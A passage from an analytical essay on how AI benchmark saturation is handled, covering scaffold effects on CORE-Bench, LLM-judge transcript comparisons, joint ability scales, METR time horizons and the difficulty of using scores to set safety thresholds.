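Accuracy was still saturated, but the agents differed in other ways. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort both scored 97.4 percent, and GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60 percent less. When Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times each, the agents succeeded 93 percent of the time, but their average confidence in their answers was only 32 percent. Their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so a user couldn't rely on it to decide which results to check.

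The scaffold turned out to matter as much as the model:

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | The developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 89.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 82.1 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3 | 84.6 | 94.9 |

GPT-5.4 ran at high reasoning effort in OpenCode and at medium effort in the other two. Setups with equal scores can also have different weaknesses. Opus 4.5 got 82.1 percent in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

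To find out whether the agents help people, five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, working either alone or with GPT-5.4, as randomly assigned. Working alone took 2.11 times as long as working with the agent. The true factor is probably larger, because five of the 25 solo sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did all the work after the initial set-up.

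These results come from small samples. A second set of 19 tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics, also produced near-perfect scores, but even 19 out of 19 is compatible with a true success rate of 83 percent. The five people in the time trial had also written the study, and they had no verified answers to check the reproductions against. Cost, consistency and time saved help someone choose an agent, but they don't show which model could do something harder.

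Scoring a task by how fast a program runs can avoid a fixed maximum score, which leaves room for better models to improve the result, at least until the program can't run any faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

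### Looking at how models reached the right answer

Two models may both solve an easy problem, but one may go straight to the answer while the other tries four wrong approaches first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other groups, tests whether such differences predict how well the models will do on harder problems.

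The researchers simulated saturation with past models. They took the models from one half-year as a reference group and called an item saturated if the best three all answered it correctly. For each model from the next half-year, they used only transcripts of saturated items that it had answered correctly, so its accuracy on them was uninformative. An LLM judge compared these transcripts in pairs with those of the reference models, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict the new model's ability on the remaining, harder items.

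Across 16 new models, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. This 5.3-fold reduction exaggerates the improvement because the errors are squared. The typical error fell from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5, a factor of 2.3.

The baseline was also weak. It set each new model's ability to the average of the older ones, although new models are usually better. Adding the usual amount of progress over half a year might have removed much of the error without using any transcripts. The other methods in the study, such as scoring each transcript separately, didn't reliably beat even this baseline. The judge's advantage was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

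The judge failed worst on the first reasoning models of early 2025, underestimating five of them by 2.1 to 3.0 units in mathematics. In the logistic model, that would make a model that is right half the time appear to be right only 5 to 11 percent of the time. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts reduced the squared error only by about half. The method is therefore least reliable when a new kind of model appears, which is when a safety team most needs a warning. Many companies also hide their models' reasoning. Without that reasoning, the judge's error in coding, cybersecurity and science was three to four times as high, although it still beat the baseline on six closed models in coding.

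In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a judge to rank models whose scores are almost tied. They collect eight models' answers to each task, ask the judge to rank them roughly, and use that ranking to set up a knockout tournament. In each match, the judge compares two answers using fixed principles and a checklist that becomes more detailed in later rounds. In one programming task, the code has to reject numbers that are not integers. The first checklist mentioned only details that the benchmark's own tests miss, while a later one included whether the code rejects 3.0.

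Comparing every pair of eight answers takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 calls to the judge, while SEAL needs about 12. SEAL's rankings had correlations of 0.83 to 1.00 with those from all 28 comparisons, and it picked the same winner on all four benchmarks. Scoring each answer separately took only 8 calls and did nearly as well, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.95.

Agreement with the full comparison also doesn't show that the ranking is right, because an LLM judge produced the full comparison too. On programming tasks, the judge may find real faults that the tests missed. But on an arithmetic problem with one correct number, two correct answers may differ mainly in style. The transcript study provides stronger evidence because it checked the judge's verdicts against harder questions, which Chen and colleagues didn't do.

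### Joining tests on one scale

Another remedy is to link the saturated test to a harder one. Ho and colleagues developed a method for Epoch AI that jointly estimates each model's ability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability. The method works because some models have scores on more than one benchmark.

A small example with three models and two tests shows how, using the logistic model with the same slope for both tests:

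| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50 | not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 88 | 12 | 2 |
| New | not tested | 73 | 5 |

If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, the old model's ability is also 0, because it answers half the questions correctly. The middle model scores 88 percent on the same test, so its ability is ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2. It scores 12 percent on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 2 units above the model's ability, at 4. The new model scores 73 percent on the hard test, so its ability is 1 unit above that difficulty, at 5. Although the old and new models have no test in common, the scale predicts that the new one would score 99 percent on the easy test and the old one 2 percent on the hard test.

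The comparison depends on the middle model, and the link it provides is weak if its score is close to a ceiling. Going from 50 to 51 percent raises the estimated ability by 0.04 units, while going from 98 to 99 percent raises it by 0.70. One percent of faulty items, or a slightly different judge, can therefore shift the estimated ability of every model beyond the link. Using many models and benchmarks provides more links, which makes the scale more reliable but doesn't remove the problem.

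Once the hardest test saturates, a joined scale also can't measure the strongest models precisely. If a model answers every item correctly, no finite ability estimate fits best, so the data give only a lower limit. Even at 99 percent on 500 items, the standard error of the estimated ability is about 0.45 units, five times as large as at 50 percent. Old tests can still contribute to a joined scale, but test developers have to add harder ones early enough that some models have informative scores on both the old and new tests.

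Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that benchmark data can show which of two models is better but not by how much, because nobody has established that a unit means the same improvement everywhere on the scale. If Lewis is right, claims that progress has doubled in speed partly reflect the choice of scale. Agreement between different scales reduces this concern somewhat. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, notes that progress on Epoch AI's index became roughly twice as fast in early 2024, about when growth in METR's task-length measure also sped up. METR's tasks are mostly about software, while the index draws on a wider range of benchmarks, so the agreement is some evidence that the speed-up doesn't just reflect METR's choice of tasks.

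### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR's measure has units that people can interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks (2025)* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays experts to attempt the tasks, times them, and then runs the model on the same tasks, six times each. A fitted curve gives the chance of success:

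P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 2 hours and k = 0.6, a model succeeds on 77 percent of half-hour tasks and 23 percent of eight-hour ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon describes task difficulty, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task in much less time.

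Horizons have no built-in maximum, but METR can only locate the 50 percent point if it has enough tasks that the model fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

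The November 2026 update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes much longer tasks, which should raise the limit. These tasks are expensive to build and time, and METR has to estimate how long people would need for some of them.

Two reanalyses suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. The blogger couldn't rule out that METR recruited stronger experts for the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time.

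In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human time is easier to interpret than points on an index, but it doesn't solve Lewis's problem with units.

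### New questions, open problems and prediction loss

Regularly replacing a test's questions keeps models from memorising them, but it doesn't separate models that are equally good at that kind of question. Scores on LiveBench, for example, stagnated at about 79 percent even though it regularly adds new questions. New questions also interrupt the time series unless some old ones stay in for a while, so that the two versions can be linked like the tests in the example above.

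Akhtar and colleagues still recommend refreshing benchmarks, as well as using larger test sets, publishing confidence intervals, and setting rules in advance for when to revise or retire a benchmark. Setting these rules would take almost no effort and would prevent arguments over whether a benchmark is finished.

Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* proposes setting problems that people haven't solved but whose solutions a program can check. FrontierMath: Open Problems does this for mathematics. Optimisation tasks also fit, because a model can beat the best human result and keep improving. Each solved problem is worth studying for its own sake, but there are few of them, so the overall success rate is a poor way to compare similar models.

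Prediction loss, the measure behind OpenAI's evidence of faster progress in 2026, doesn't require any questions. Every piece of text in the sample is a measurement, so the sampling error can be very small, and there is no answer key to get wrong. The loss also has a limit, because no model can predict an arbitrary choice such as a stranger's phone number, and nobody knows exactly where that limit is. A fair comparison requires text that none of the models has seen, and companies rarely publish the probabilities that outsiders would need to calculate the loss. The loss can also miss what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so it can supplement tests of actual tasks but can't replace them.

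### When a decision depends on the score

Developers' safety policies set levels of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and a law could work the same way. A saturated test is still good evidence that a model has reached such a level. If a rule requires extra security for any model that scores above 80 percent on a test of hacking skills, a model that scores 98 percent needs it. But that score can't show whether the model also falls under a stricter set of rules for much more capable models, because a model far beyond the test would score about the same as one that has just mastered it.

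When releasing a model, developers often have to show that it is still below a threshold. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI (2026)* describes how they used hard, unsaturated tests to do this, and warns that such tests are running out. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound from the results. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgment partly on the general trend, the model's poor choices in an open-ended task, and a little information from Anthropic.

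A low score isn't a safe upper bound on a model's ability either. GPT-5.4 solved 51 percent of the corrected CORE-Bench tasks in one scaffold and 95 percent in another, at the same reasoning effort. A developer claiming that a model is below a threshold therefore has to show that it tried hard to get a good result from the model.

As public tests lose their value, evaluators depend more on what developers tell them. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, where success can be checked automatically. It based this judgment mainly on one programming task and on information from Anthropic. For its broader, heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic that month, METR saw much more internal evidence. These judgments may be better informed than a benchmark score, but outsiders can't reproduce them.

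### Work that is hard to score

Most of these remedies work best where answers are easy to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. If they are right, scores on nearly all the benchmarks discussed so far overstate how quickly AI is becoming useful for work that depends on judgment.

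There is good evidence of a gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's own index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

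It is harder to establish whether the gap is growing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's index with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months in both settings, a factor of 33 means that real work lags by a constant 20 months or so. Naam disputes this reading, arguing that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October. But four months is a short period, and the extrapolated horizons lie in the range where METR's measurements are least reliable.

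The strongest evidence that models can help with open-ended work comes from AI research, which involves plenty of judgment. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR found that progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributes most of that acceleration to AI and sees no bottleneck that would prevent more. If models were useless for the open-ended parts of research, we would expect those parts to be holding back the rest by now.

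A doubling in the speed of AI progress would not prove that models had improved at open-ended work. If checkable tasks make up half the work behind each new model, and AI cut the time they take to almost nothing, progress would be about 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 times as fast even if people did the rest at their old pace. A fourfold speed-up would be much harder to explain this way, because checkable tasks would have to make up at least three quarters of the work. A more direct test would be to give the same open-ended tasks to several generations of models and have people judge the results without knowing which model produced them.
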